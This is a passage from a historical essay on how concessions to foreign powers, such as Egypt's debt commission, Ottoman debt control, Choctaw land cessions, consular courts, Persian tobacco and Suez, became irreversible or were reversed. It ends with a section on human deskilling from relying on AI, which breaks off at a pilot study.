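Shortly before the share sale, Ismail asked Britain for two financial officials to work under his own finance minister, hoping to reassure lenders. Britain first sent a member of parliament, Stephen Cave, who wanted to see all of Egypt's accounts. Ismail was reluctant because he feared that if he opened the books to one power, he could not refuse the others, and an international commission would follow. But the bankers would not lend until they had seen Cave's report, so he agreed. France and Italy promptly pressed him to accept similar missions.

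According to Country Studies, Cave concluded that Egypt was solvent and needed time, but its creditors would not wait. Ismail defaulted in April 1876. On 2 May, France, Italy and Austria led the creation of the Caisse de la Dette Publique, the debt commission he had feared. Its members represented the creditor states, and the taxes of the most productive provinces went straight to it. Britain sent no delegate until 1877. Britain and France also each got a controller over Egypt's finances.

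By 1877 debt payments took more than 60 per cent of Egypt's revenue. Egypt kept paying, but this didn't satisfy the powers. In 1878 a European commission of inquiry recommended limits on Ismail's power, and he had to accept a cabinet that included Europeans.

### The national plan of 1879

The new cabinet put 2,500 army officers on half-pay to save money, and some of them marched on the finance ministry and occupied it. The European ministers also wanted Egypt to declare itself bankrupt. In April 1879 a group of landowners, officials, religious leaders and officers proposed a rival plan, which rejected bankruptcy, promised to pay Egypt's debts without foreign control, and called for a parliament with real power over the government. Ismail accepted the plan, dismissed the Europeans and appointed an Egyptian cabinet.

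Evelyn Baring (later Lord Cromer) and Charles Rivers Wilson, two British officials in Egypt's financial administration, claimed that Ismail had staged the whole movement. EzzelArab (2000), in *Nineteenth Century Expressions of Economic Nationalism in Egypt*, disagrees. Ismail certainly knew about the meetings and was in touch with the organizers, but they had their own reasons to act. The Europeans threatened the organizers' posts and tax privileges, and the plan would have paid the debt in ways that suited large landowners. Wilson is also a poor witness because he was one of the ministers who lost their jobs.

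The landowners had been doing well before the Europeans arrived and wanted the old arrangement back. Local beneficiaries can therefore defend a country's independence, just as they can defend a concession.

The Egyptian cabinet lasted less than three months. EzzelArab attributes its failure to lack of money, and its hopes of a Rothschild loan were fading. The cabinet had to pay the creditors in full and on time to prove that Egypt didn't need them in charge, but it had inherited a government that could barely pay its own officers.

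Britain and France then pressed the sultan to remove Ismail, who on 26 June 1879 received a telegram addressed to "the ex-khedive Ismail". Ismail had spent years and a fortune buying privileges from Istanbul, but the sultan could still dismiss him, and the creditors' governments had more influence over the sultan than Ismail did.

Ismail's son Tawfiq was easier to manage. The British and French controllers returned, and in July 1880 the Law of Liquidation limited the Egyptian government to half of its revenue and gave the rest to the debt commission.

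### The occupation of 1882

Resentment of foreign control then spread through the army. In January 1882 its leading figure, Colonel Ahmad Urabi, joined the government, and Britain and France responded with a joint note supporting Tawfiq, which made Urabi's party more popular. Riots broke out in Alexandria. In July a British fleet bombarded the city, and in September a British army of 20,000 men defeated Urabi and took Cairo. The British called the occupation temporary, but it lasted 72 years.

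Britain had motives besides debt for intervening in Egypt. *Country Studies* stresses the Suez Canal and the route to India. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) mentions two other explanations from earlier historians, which are attacks on British property in Alexandria and Prime Minister William Gladstone's large personal investment in Egyptian bonds. These motives are compatible, and nobody can say how Britain would have acted on only one of them.

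Debt also contributed indirectly. The spending cuts that creditors imposed had helped turn the army against the government, which gave Britain an opportunity to invade.

Creditors' control is a poor explanation for why the British stayed in Egypt. Egypt owed about ten times its annual revenue when they arrived. They settled the debt in 1883, and a decade later Egypt owed about five times its revenue and could borrow at roughly half the old interest rate. If the purpose of the occupation had been to restore Egypt's finances, it could have ended in the 1890s. By then Britain had an army in the country and a canal to protect, and Britain decided when the work was finished.

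### The Ottoman Public Debt Administration

The Ottoman Empire took its first foreign loan in 1854 and had stopped paying by 1876, when it owed about £200 million. Its older concessions helped cause the debt, because commercial treaties prevented it from raising customs duties. Adam Block, who represented British and Belgian bondholders and is quoted in Birdal's *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*, complained that "the fetters of a contractual trade regime" deprived the state of the money it needed for reform. His clients would have gained from higher Ottoman revenue, so he was not neutral, but a government that can't raise its duties will have to borrow sooner.

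In 1881 the sultan decreed that certain revenues, such as the taxes on salt, spirits and stamps, would go to a council of the bondholders' representatives. This council, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, collected the money itself and paid it to the creditors. Mitchener and Weidenmier point out that the decree was an Ottoman law in form but in effect an agreement with foreigners. The bondholders had their governments behind them, so a sultan could not repeal it as freely as an ordinary law.

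Foreign control of Ottoman revenue did not lead to occupation. Tunçer's *Fiscal Control and Political Cooperation*, a chapter in *Sovereign Debt and International Financial Control* (2015), finds that the Ottoman government never lost its political sovereignty as Egypt did, although its creditors had considerable influence on its taxes and money. *Leveraging Foreign Control*, a later study of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, suggests that the government chose to cooperate with the creditors because this helped it contain powerful local figures in the provinces. The Qing had valued their foreign customs inspectors for much the same reason. Şen's *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)* likewise treats the administration as the joint work of bondholders, foreign governments and Ottoman officials.

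Cooperation can't explain everything. Egypt had paid its creditors faithfully in 1877, but they still demanded more. Greece came under foreign financial control in 1898, and although Tunçer describes political resistance there, no power occupied the country for it. The Ottoman government probably also benefited from being surrounded by several strong powers, none of which wanted another to take Istanbul. In Egypt, by contrast, the French withdrew their ships before the bombardment and left Britain to act alone.

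The Ottoman arrangement was hard to end for a different reason. The bondholders trusted their own tax collectors, so the government could borrow again, and at lower interest. It could not have dismissed the collectors without giving up new loans or paying off the old ones.

### What usually followed a default

Egypt and the Ottoman Empire are famous cases, and famous cases tend to be extreme. Mitchener and Weidenmier looked at every government debt default they could find between 1870 and 1913, 43 in all, by 25 countries. Twelve defaults, or 28 per cent, led to what they call a supersanction, meaning military pressure or foreign control of the defaulter's finances. In another six, private creditors took over assets such as railways or land. Another version of the study, *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?*, puts the chance of a supersanction at over 30 per cent.

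They then asked whether supersanctions made investors more confident. A risky country has to offer a higher return than a safe one, and the gap reflects how likely investors think default is. Suppose British government bonds pay 3 per cent and a foreign bond pays 8. If investors expect to lose everything in a default and put its probability at *p*, the two bonds have the same expected return when 8 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 3. That makes *p* about 4.6 per cent. If the country can later borrow at 5 per cent, *p* has fallen to about 1.9 per cent.

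Mitchener and Weidenmier estimated the default risk of 25 bonds that five countries issued before a supersanction and 17 that they issued afterwards. The average estimated risk of losing the whole investment fell from 4.3 to 1.6 per cent. Assuming that investors expected to lose only their interest, it fell from 57 to 34 per cent. The risk fell in Egypt, Greece, the Ottoman Empire and Costa Rica and rose slightly in Nicaragua, which had just fought a war.

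Borrowing was becoming cheaper for poorer countries in general, so some of the fall in the defaulters' borrowing costs might have happened anyway. But the extra interest that investors demanded from them also fell sharply relative to Chile's, and Chile had paid its debts throughout. The defaulters spent nearly 47 per cent of the period before the supersanctions in default, and almost none of the period afterwards.

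This is decent but not conclusive evidence that foreign control made repayment more likely. Nobody knows what these countries would have done if the creditors had left them alone, and Egypt, Greece and the Ottoman Empire issued 36 of the 42 bonds. Hanedar (2018), in *How did investors view the reforms and supervisory organisations*, also finds that many of the Ottoman reforms and supervisory bodies did not seem promising to investors.

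The results say much less about whether a country lost control for good. Investors would have felt safer whether a government had recovered its strength or had simply lost the power to refuse them. The histories of the countries are more useful here. Four of the 12 supersanctions were blockades or threats of force, as when Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902. In the other eight, foreigners took over part of the country's finances:

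| Country | Foreign financial control, by Mitchener and Weidenmier's dates | Political position by 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunis | 1870–81 | French protectorate |
| Egypt | 1881–1913 | Under British occupation |
| Ottoman Empire | 1882–1913 | Independent |
| Serbia | 1895–1913 | Independent |
| Greece | 1898–1913 | Independent |
| Santo Domingo | 1905–13 | Independent |
| Morocco | 1905–11 | French protectorate |
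| Liberia | 1912–13 | Independent |

Three of the eight lost their independence as well as their revenue, but that is only three of 43 defaults. By 1913, creditors had not handed control back to a still-independent government in any of the eight. Mitchener and Weidenmier put the average length of supersanctions at about 11 years, but the true average must be longer because six of these arrangements were still running when their data end in 1913. The United States also occupied Santo Domingo later, in 1916.

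So default seldom cost a country its independence, but a country that let foreigners collect its taxes rarely got rid of them quickly.

### Jefferson and the Choctaw debts

Most of these creditors wanted their money back, but President Thomas Jefferson hoped to use debt to obtain land. On 27 February 1803 he wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, about the government's trading houses, which sold goods to Native peoples. In the passage published as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, he said he would be "glad to see the good & influential individuals among them run in debt". He wrote that when they owed more than they could pay, they became willing to settle by giving up land.

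In the letter, which he called "unofficial and private," Jefferson said the trading houses should sell at prices that only covered their costs. He wanted land quickly because France was about to take over New Orleans, and Native peoples could then look to the French for support.

The plan exploited the fact that a chief might run up a debt for himself but repay it with land that belonged to the whole nation. In Hawaii, the planters had likewise wanted the king to give up a harbour the planters didn't own in exchange for their market access.

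In November 1805 the Choctaws, who could no longer play European suppliers off against one another, ceded over four million acres in what are now Mississippi and Alabama. Oklahoma State University's *A Treaty of Limits* gives the terms. The United States paid $50,500, little more than a cent an acre, and $48,000 of that was for the chiefs to settle debts to traders and to pay for stolen livestock and other damage. The nation was to receive goods worth $3,000 a year. Three leading chiefs got $500 each and another $150 a year while they held office.

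This looks like Jefferson's plan at work, but the creditor was Panton, Leslie & Company, a British firm trading from Spanish Florida, rather than one of his trading houses. The firm claimed that the Choctaws owed it $46,000. It had first asked the United States to let Native nations pay it in land, according to American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805*. The government refused to let a private company have the land but was happy to buy it and let the money go to the firm. Jefferson had expanded the trading houses partly to take business from this firm, according to Access Genealogy's *Jefferson, Mixed Bloods and Frontier Defense*.

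Jefferson did want debts to lead to cessions, and in this case they did, but the lender was a rival of his government. Something similar had happened a few months earlier to the Chickasaws, the Choctaws' northern neighbours. When American officials asked them for land, two of their leaders said they had none to sell. But members of the nation turned out to owe traders more than $20,000, and in July 1805 the Chickasaws gave up 2.25 million acres in return for payment of $20,000 of that debt, according to Chickasaw.tv's *A deal struck with the federal government*.

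Both nations paid their debts with hunting land. They bought goods with deerskins, so each cession made it harder to stay out of debt afterwards. Egypt made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when it sold its canal shares. Unlike a tax that foreign creditors collect, the land the two nations ceded could not be recovered once the debt was settled.

### Did debt matter without force?

The main objection to treating debt as a cause of irreversibility is that it mattered only where force backed it. When some American states stopped paying their British creditors in the 1840s, no government used force against them. Argentina, Spain and Portugal all defaulted between 1870 and 1913 without losing control of their revenue. Mitchener and Weidenmier themselves say that governments usually stepped in when the defaulter had strategic or military importance to them. The blockade of Venezuela even benefited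 the countries that took part, because a tribunal at The Hague ruled that they should be paid before the other creditor countries.

On this view, debt was an excuse, and a power that wanted a country's canal or harbour would have found another. Hawaii, for example, lost its independence without a debt crisis.

For occupations and protectorates, the objection is largely right. Britain took Egypt because it had the power to and because the Suez Canal ran through it. But creditors sometimes gained a lot without warships. Peru defaulted in 1876, and in the settlement its bondholders cancelled the debt in exchange for the state railways for 66 years, five million acres of public land and two million tons of guano, a valuable fertiliser. Peru agreed because it was broke and wanted to borrow again, but it sold no significant new loans in London afterwards.

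Debt and force are also linked, because an indebted government has less to spend on soldiers. In Egypt, the creditors' ministers cut officers' pay three years before the British landed. The Nizam of Hyderabad fell into arrears for troops that British officers commanded, so he could not use them against the Company. A government that withdrew a concession on the first day would also have faced gunboats, but one that waited was poorer and had foreigners inside its treasury.

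Debt also gave outside powers a shared interest. Britain and France were rivals in Egypt, but both had bondholders to protect, and in 1879 they acted together to remove Ismail. Without the debt, one might have tried to stop the other.

### The dispute over "debt-trap diplomacy"

In 2017 the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney accused China of deliberately lending poor countries more than they could repay so that it could demand ports, natural resources or military access in return, according to E-International Relations' summary of his argument. The phrase "debt-trap diplomacy" spread quickly among Western officials and journalists. The alleged strategy is the same as Jefferson's plan, except that the lender is a Chinese bank instead of a trading house.

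The best-known example is the port of Hambantota in Sri Lanka. Chinese state banks financed most of the construction, the port lost money, and in 2017 Sri Lanka leased it to a Chinese state-owned company for 99 years.

Deborah Brautigam, who studies Chinese lending at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the charge of "debt-trap diplomacy" is mostly a myth. *A critical look at Chinese 'debt-trap diplomacy'* (Brautigam, 2020) traces how the story spread and uses the cases of Sri Lanka, Angola, Djibouti and Venezuela to challenge it. She had also drawn on a survey of more than 3,000 Chinese infrastructure projects, which she discussed in an interview with ChinaFile.

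The details of the Hambantota lease support her. The Chinese company paid about $1.1 billion for the lease, which Sri Lanka used to strengthen its foreign reserves, and the government still owed the Chinese loans for the port's construction. Most of its foreign debt was to other lenders, including Western investors who had bought its bonds. The lease resembles Ismail's share sale more than the Choctaw treaty, because in both sales a government short of cash sold a strategic asset to a foreign power that had not engineered the shortage.

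That is a good answer to the charge of a plot but a weaker one to the worry about reversibility. Carmody (2020), in *Dependence not debt-trap diplomacy*, agrees that the accusation is largely unjustified but argues that borrowers are becoming more dependent. Egypt became dependent on lenders who mainly wanted interest payments. Sri Lanka would have to compensate the company to end the lease early, and it has been even shorter of money since 2017.

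Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt in April 2022. It then spent years negotiating with China, India, its bondholders and the International Monetary Fund. The Fund set conditions on the country's taxes and spending, but no creditor sent ships or took over its customs houses.

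## Concessions that were taken back

Historians remember Hyderabad and Egypt because their concessions turned out so badly for them. These cases show how a concession can become irreversible, but not how often that happens.

Suppose rulers grant 100 concessions, of which 20 become irreversible and 80 end quietly. Historians write about all 20 irreversible ones, because those changed the fate of countries, but about only 5 of the others. Someone who reads every history finds that 20 out of 25 concessions became irreversible, or 80 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. The missing cases also make it hard to judge causes. Even if all 20 irreversible concessions involved debt, debt may not be the cause, because it may have been equally common among the 75 that nobody wrote about.

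Scholars who had studied fast-growing countries such as South Korea and Taiwan concluded that repressing trade unions helped economies grow. When the political scientist Barbara Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the connection almost disappeared.

### How British consular courts ended

*Legal Imperialism*, by the political scientist Turan Kayaoğlu, provides a nearly complete list for one kind of concession. It covers sixteen places where Britain once had its own courts and describes how each arrangement ended. In Japan, Turkey, Iran, Thailand and China, the local government recovered jurisdiction by negotiation. In the other eleven, a foreign power occupied the country or made it a protectorate, and the new ruler's courts replaced the British consular courts.

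About a third of these countries got their jurisdiction back and kept their independence, but the rate depends heavily on when we count. By the end of 1914 the arrangement had ended in twelve of the sixteen places, and of those only Japan had negotiated its way out. The remaining four countries all negotiated their way out later, the last of them in 1943.

The list covers only one privilege and one holder, and a country with consular courts didn't necessarily lose its independence because of them. Some of the dates are also debatable. Kayaoğlu dates the end of British extraterritoriality in Egypt to 1914, when Britain declared a protectorate, but the historian Aimee Genell (2026), in *From Law to Force*, notes that Europeans and Americans in Egypt stayed exempt from local authority until 1949.

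### Japan, 1858–1911

The treaties Japan signed in 1858 gave it no right to end them. Under the American treaty, which Townsend Harris negotiated and other countries largely copied, Americans accused of offences against Japanese were tried by their own consuls, and an appendix fixed Japan's customs duties. The treaty had no end date, only an article allowing for revisions that the two sides might agree after 4 July 1872. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) reports that foreign envoys got Japan's import duties cut to a uniform 5 per cent in 1866.

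Japan's concession was therefore much harder to revoke legally than the early Ottoman ones, but it was less entrenched in other ways. Foreigners could live and trade only in a few ports, so few Japanese outside them depended on the arrangement. The government borrowed in London in 1870 and 1873, but not again until the late 1890s. The British and French garrisons at Yokohama, which the treaties had never provided for, left in 1875.

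Japan's main obstacle was that the powers acted together. In 1873 the small Italian community seemed willing to give up some of its legal protection in return for access to the silk markets inland, but the other powers pressed Italy to back away. In 1878 Japan offered the Americans similar terms. The other powers announced that if the Americans accepted, they too would claim the new trading rights under their most-favoured-nation clauses, but without accepting Japanese jurisdiction. Any deal with one country would therefore have given Japan's best bargaining chip to all of them in return for a concession from only one. Many British residents also feared that a retreat in Japan would endanger Britain's much larger interests in China.

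Japan first tried to negotiate with the treaty powers together, and in January 1882 the ministers of twelve of them met in Tokyo. Japan proposed to end consular jurisdiction in five years, with foreign judges sitting in Japanese courts until then. In return, it would open the whole country to foreigners. A second conference approved a similar draft, but the Japanese public strongly opposed the foreign judges and the promise to submit Japan's laws to foreign governments for approval.

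The government then signed separate treaties with the United States, in February 1889, and with Germany and Russia, according to American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan*. Secretary of State James Blaine kept the American treaty from the Senate. But the united front was weakening, and in 1890 Britain agreed to revision, provided that Japan waited five years for jurisdiction over foreigners and that its new legal codes had worked satisfactorily for a year before then.

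Meanwhile Japan had been demanding more. In 1882 it had offered to appoint foreign judges, but by 1890 it argued that a country with Western-style codes and a parliament needed none. It had also built most of the legal system it needed to try foreigners itself. The French jurist Gustave Boissonade drafted a penal code that came into force in 1882, and a civil code followed in 1898.

Britain signed the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* (text in "The World and Japan" Database) on 16 July 1894. The treaty left the timing largely to Japan, whose government could give notice after four years, and the British courts would close a year after that. In 1871 the powers had given the Ottomans no date and had told them only that very deep reforms must come first. A month after Britain signed, Sir Edward Grey, a junior minister, told a member of parliament that British jurisdiction in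 Japan would "eventually cease" (Hansard). It ended in 1899.

In exchange, Japan opened the interior, agreed to a new tariff schedule attached to the treaty, and promised to leave foreigners' perpetual leases in the old settlements as they were. In 1905 a tribunal at The Hague ruled that the leases also exempted the buildings on the land from Japanese tax, and Japan didn't end the leases until 1942.

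Japan took longer to recover control of its tariff than to recover jurisdiction. The 1894 treaty ran for twelve years from the day it took effect, and near the end of that term either side could give a year's notice to terminate it. Japan let the treaty run out, whereas the Ottoman tariff of 1861 had stayed in force past its fixed term. In 1911 Japan signed a new treaty that let it set its own duties, although it made some concessions to Britain. By then it had beaten Russia in a war and had been Britain's ally for almost a decade. Recovering both powers had taken 53 years from the first commercial treaty and 39 from the first serious request.

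### Turkey, 1914–1923

The Ottomans had been asking for an end to the capitulations since 1856, and by the 1890s they too could find individual powers willing to agree. In 1890, according to Cassano, German diplomats were prepared to accept it as long as every other state signed. Austria-Hungary promised its support in 1909, in a settlement over its annexation of Bosnia, and so did Italy when it took Libya. These promises committed each power to little, since nothing would happen unless the others agreed.

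The outbreak of the First World War gave the Ottoman government a chance to bargain for an end to the capitulations. In the summer of 1914 it offered Britain and France its neutrality in exchange for abolition, although it had already signed a secret alliance with Germany. The guarantees they offered were inadequate, so on 9 September it told the embassies that the capitulations would end on 1 October.

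Even Germany and Austria-Hungary, which were friendly to the Ottoman Empire, joined the Allies in rejecting its announcement that it was abolishing foreign privileges (Kayaoğlu 2010, *The Ottoman Empire's Elusive Dream of Sovereignty*). But none of them could do much about it. In October the Ottoman government closed the foreign post offices, raised customs duties, began to tax foreigners, shut the consular courts and entered the war. Germany accepted abolition in January 1917, when it needed the Ottoman alliance more than it needed its privileges.

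The Ottoman government revoked the concession quickly but struggled to make the revocation last. After the Ottoman defeat in 1918, the armistice restored almost all the old privileges. The Treaty of Sèvres in 1920 extended them to Allied countries that had never had them, including Japan, which had spent decades getting rid of the same privileges at home. The treaty also called for a commission of four powers to design a new court system, which the Turkish government had to promise in advance to accept.

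The Turkish Nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected the treaty and built an army. They defeated Greece in 1922, and the Allies had to negotiate again. At Lausanne, the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, and the Turkish delegation repeated the nineteenth-century quarrel over whether the capitulations were binding treaties or revocable grants. The talks broke down for more than two months, but in July 1923 the parties accepted "the complete abolition" of the capitulations "in every respect".

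The Allies had wanted a transitional regime for their citizens. They got a declaration on the courts that lasted five years and a convention on the rights of foreigners that lasted seven, and the convention gave Turks the same rights abroad. Turkey also accepted limits on raising its tariffs until 1929. It took over a large share of the Ottoman debt, which it finished paying in 1954, but the bondholders' council no longer collected Turkey's taxes.

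The end of the capitulations also involved human losses that are easy to miss in the diplomatic record. Many of the people who had profited from foreign protection were Ottoman Greeks and Armenians. From 1915 the Ottoman government deported and killed most of its Armenian subjects, and the population exchange agreed at Lausanne confirmed the departure of about 1.2 million Orthodox Christians. By 1923 the local beneficiaries of the capitulations had largely gone, but their removal should not be counted as a method of ending concessions.

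### Reform, power or rivalry

Historians and political scientists disagree about why the holders gave way. Kayaoğlu (2007), in *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, compares Japan with China and argues that the timing depended mainly on legal reform, because Western governments gave up their courts in a country once it had a working state-run legal system. He argues that neither military power nor cultural prejudice explains the pattern.

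Kayaoğlu's best evidence against power as the explanation is that many weak countries held these privileges. In 1905 a bomb meant for the sultan killed 26 people in Istanbul, and a Belgian, Charles Edouard Joris, confessed to preparing and placing it. An Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium insisted that only its own consul could try him, and the Ottoman government eventually let him go, although Belgium could hardly have threatened it with war. Kayaoğlu also points out that Western powers never imposed such courts on Latin America, where their merchants made similar complaints.

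The Belgian case is weaker evidence than it looks. A great power had reason to defend a small one's privileges because an exception for Belgians would have set a precedent against everyone else. The British had the same worry about Japan, which could have set a precedent for China.

The order of events also helps identify the causes. Britain signed its treaty with Japan nine days before Japan's first battle against China, so victories in that war can't explain the treaty, and Britain had made Japan's new legal codes one of its conditions. In Turkey, the balance of power explains the change better than legal reform does. The Ottoman Empire had had commercial and criminal codes on European lines since the 1850s, but the powers kept their concessions. They gave them up in 1923 after losing the means to insist on them, three years before Turkey adopted its new civil code from Switzerland. Daffar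 and Naser Eddin (2025), in *The Treaty of Lausanne 1922-1923 and Its Impact on the Ottoman Empire*, cite a similar reading by scholars who study the balance of power.

China fits neither explanation well. Its Nationalist government declared an end to extraterritoriality from January 1930 but never enforced the declaration. On 11 January 1943, the United States and Britain gave it up in two treaties, which The China Project's *A long war won* (2023) counts as one of China's longest-fought victories. According to Kayaoğlu's *China's Struggle for Sovereignty* (2010), however, China was not lobbying much for abolition at the time. Some historians see the treaties as a gesture of support for an ally, or a reply to Japanese propaganda. Others point out that the war had already ended the system in practice. Japan held Shanghai and most other treaty ports, so the two governments were giving up courts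 they could no longer run.

Whether rivalry among the powers holding concessions mattered depends partly on which negotiations one looks at. Kayaoğlu finds that the powers kept a united front at every major conference, in Tokyo in 1882, in Washington in 1921 and at Lausanne. Hoare, in Cortazzi and colleagues, finds that the front in Japan broke down as each power saw a chance to gain trade or influence. Both can be right, because the front broke down in separate talks. Japan did better once it stopped negotiating with all the powers together, while the Porte could not use German goodwill because Germany had made it conditional on unanimity among the powers.

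The three cases make more sense if we ask what the privilege was still worth to its holder and how hard it would have been to keep. In Japan, reform made the consular courts less necessary, and Britain gained access to the interior by giving them up. Keeping the capitulations in Turkey would have meant another war, which France and Italy had openly ruled out. In China, the holders had nothing left to keep. Legal reform was probably essential for Japan, but only because Japan did not intend to fight for its jurisdiction and still had something to trade for it.

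### Persia's tobacco, 1890–1892

The quickest reversal took less than two years. In March 1890 the shah of Persia, Naser al-Din, gave a British promoter, Major G. F. Talbot, a fifty-year monopoly on buying, selling and exporting all the country's tobacco. In return, Talbot's company was to pay £15,000 a year and a quarter of its profits.

Nikki Keddie's *Religion and Rebellion in Iran* (1966) describes how merchants and clerics organised against the tobacco monopoly. In December 1891 a religious ruling in the name of Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the leading Shia cleric of the day, forbade the use of tobacco, and people stopped smoking across the country. The boycott made the monopoly nearly worthless. It overcame the free-rider problem because believers who smoked would have been disobeying their religion. In January 1892 the shah cancelled the whole concession.

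The shah could take back the tobacco concession because it had changed little so far. The company had started buying tobacco only the year before and had built little. The merchants it was supposed to replace still had their customers, warehouses and knowledge of the trade, so they could carry on. A few courtiers had taken payments for supporting the grant, but no large group yet depended on it. Russia disliked the British monopoly, and Britain asked for compensation instead of sending ships. Ten years later, the shah would probably have faced a company with agents in every province and no experienced Persian merchants to take over.

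Even so, the £500,000 that Persia agreed to pay was a large sum for a poor government. It borrowed the money at 6 per cent from the British-owned Imperial Bank of Persia, with the customs of the Persian Gulf ports as security. The shah went from receiving at least £15,000 a year to paying £30,000 in interest in the first year.

The bank itself came out of an earlier cancellation. In 1872 the shah granted Baron Julius de Reuter, founder of the news agency, an enormous concession over railways, mines and much else, and he cancelled it the next year. Reuter pursued his claim until 1889, when he accepted the right to open the bank instead.

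In 1900 Persia took a Russian loan of 22.5 million roubles and used part of it to pay off the British one. Russia took most of the remaining customs revenue as security and barred Persia from borrowing elsewhere without its consent. The shah had cancelled the tobacco monopoly early enough to avoid the usual causes of irreversibility, but paying for the cancellation contributed to Persia's debt.

### Suez, 1956

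When Ismail wanted better terms from the canal company in the 1860s, the French emperor decided what he should pay. By 1956 Egypt was much freer. The international debt commission had closed in 1940, and by the end of the Second World War Britain owed Egypt several hundred million pounds for wartime supplies. In 1954 Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal zone, and the last left in June 1956. Six weeks later, on 26 July, President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company.

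Nasser had the advantage that Vernon's theory predicts for a host government, but he needed pilots to take ships through the canal. The company employed about 200 pilots, only about 40 of them Egyptian, and British and French officials expected traffic to break down without the others. In mid-September most of the foreign pilots left together, with the company's encouragement. Egypt's new canal authority, under the engineer Mahmoud Younis, worked its Egyptian and Greek pilots very hard, recruited more from abroad and kept the ships moving.

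The canal company had Egyptian pilots partly because Egypt's government had insisted in 1949, when the concession still had almost twenty years to run, that the company agree to hire more Egyptians. Forty pilots were too few to run the canal comfortably, but enough to keep it open while others learned. The Chinese customs service under Aglen, by contrast, had kept Chinese staff out of senior posts.

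Britain and France then tried to retake the canal by force. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan among the three governments, and British and French troops landed a week later. Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it. Egypt was losing militarily, but the United States opposed the invasion and refused to help Britain stop a run on the pound. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and withdrew their troops before Christmas. The canal reopened in the spring of 1957 under Egyptian management.

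American pressure was probably decisive in the end. The pilots mattered earlier, because a breakdown in September would have given Britain and France a much better case for taking over the canal and made it harder for Washington to oppose them.

Nasser had promised shareholders the last closing price of their shares on the Paris exchange. In a 1958 settlement that the World Bank helped broker, Egypt instead agreed to pay the Suez Canal Company 28.3 million Egyptian pounds in instalments and let it keep its assets abroad. The company became an investment firm. The British government still owned about 44 per cent of it, so part of Egypt's payment was for the shares that Ismail had sold to Britain in 1875.

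According to Nasser's speech announcing the nationalisation, the canal earned about £35 million in 1955, and Egypt received about £1 million of it. An Egyptian pound was worth slightly more than a British one, so the compensation was less than one year's tolls before running costs. It was low partly because the concession would have expired in 1968 anyway. In a sense, Egypt fought a war to get its canal back twelve years early. Waiting might have worked, but it had risks, since the company had sought a forty-year extension in 1910 with British support, which an Egyptian assembly turned down.

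### The cases side by side

These reversals are a small, hand-picked sample. They are famous, well documented and mostly dramatic, and whoever marks the causes in each case already knows how it ended. The table below can suggest which causes matter, but it can't give reliable rates.

Sunk infrastructure was present both in concessions that were taken back and in those that became permanent. The canal would earn tolls for whoever held it, but Hawaii's mills needed a market that only Congress could open. Turkey had debt and local beneficiaries and still withdrew its concessions, although it had to win a war first.

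The clearest difference between the concessions that were reversed and those that were not is whether the ceding side had lost forces or skills. In all four reversals, the ceding side could still do the work or could quickly assemble people who could. Hyderabad and Egypt after 1882 could not defend themselves without Britain, and neither got free until Britain was ready to leave. Part of this pattern follows from how reversibility in practice is defined. Keeping skills was not always enough, though, since Hawaii had lost none that mattered and still could not withdraw.

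| Case | Sunk infrastructure | Lost forces or skills | Local beneficiaries | Debt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1858–1911 | Little | No | Few | Little | Recovered jurisdiction in 1899 and tariffs in 1911, by treaty |
| Turkey, 1914–23 | Yes, much of it foreign-owned | No | Many, until the war | Heavy | Recovered jurisdiction in 1923, after years of war |
| Persia's tobacco, 1890–92 | Very little | No | A few courtiers | None before, £500,000 after | Cancelled within two years, with compensation |
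| Suez, 1956 | Yes, the canal | Partly, few Egyptian pilots | Few | No | Kept the canal after a short war and paid the company |
| Hawaii, 1876–98 | Yes, mills and irrigation | No | Yes, the planters | No | Lost its independence |
| Hyderabad, from 1798 | No | Yes, and the choice of supplier | Unclear | Yes, for troops | Never recovered Berar; the alliance lasted until 1947 |
| Egypt after 1882 | Yes, the canal | Yes, Britain disbanded the army | Yes, the khedive and his circle | Heavy | British troops stayed until 1956 |

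## What studies show about skill loss with AI

The sides that got their concessions back could still do the work themselves. To test whether people who delegate work to AI can still do it themselves, researchers let people work with an AI system, then take it away and measure what they can do alone. The results so far conflict, partly because people can do worse without a tool for different reasons.

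### Why someone might do worse without AI

Suppose a radiologist could find 90 of every 100 tumours before her hospital bought an AI system. After five years with the system, she finds only 80 when it is off. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. A younger colleague who learned the job with the system finds 70 without it and has never done better alone. This is never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill because the tool did the work that would have been practice.

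Another radiologist could still find 90 tumours alone, but she looks less carefully when the AI is on and misses the same tumours it does. She trusts it too much but hasn't lost any skill. Someone else in the department has forgotten how to develop X-ray film, which is harmless offloading because the hospital stopped using film years ago.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, adds the idea of mis-skilling, which means learning something flawed that passes for real competence. It also describes an experiment on over-trust, in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation. The students' confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

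Awadh's army suffered from both deskilling and never-skilling, because its ageing soldiers got out of practice and nobody trained replacements. Over-trust is a milder problem. A commander who posts no sentries because his ally is keeping watch can post them again tonight. But if he posts none for twenty years, his men will forget how to keep watch, so over-trust can turn into deskilling.

Handing a skill to AI is harmless only if nobody will need that skill again, even when the AI is unavailable or wrong. A programmer may never need to write a whole program unaided but still need to understand one well enough to spot the AI's mistakes.

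### Pilots

Airlines automated much of their pilots' work decades before hospitals used AI. Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and two colleagues tested the effects in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and graded their flying.

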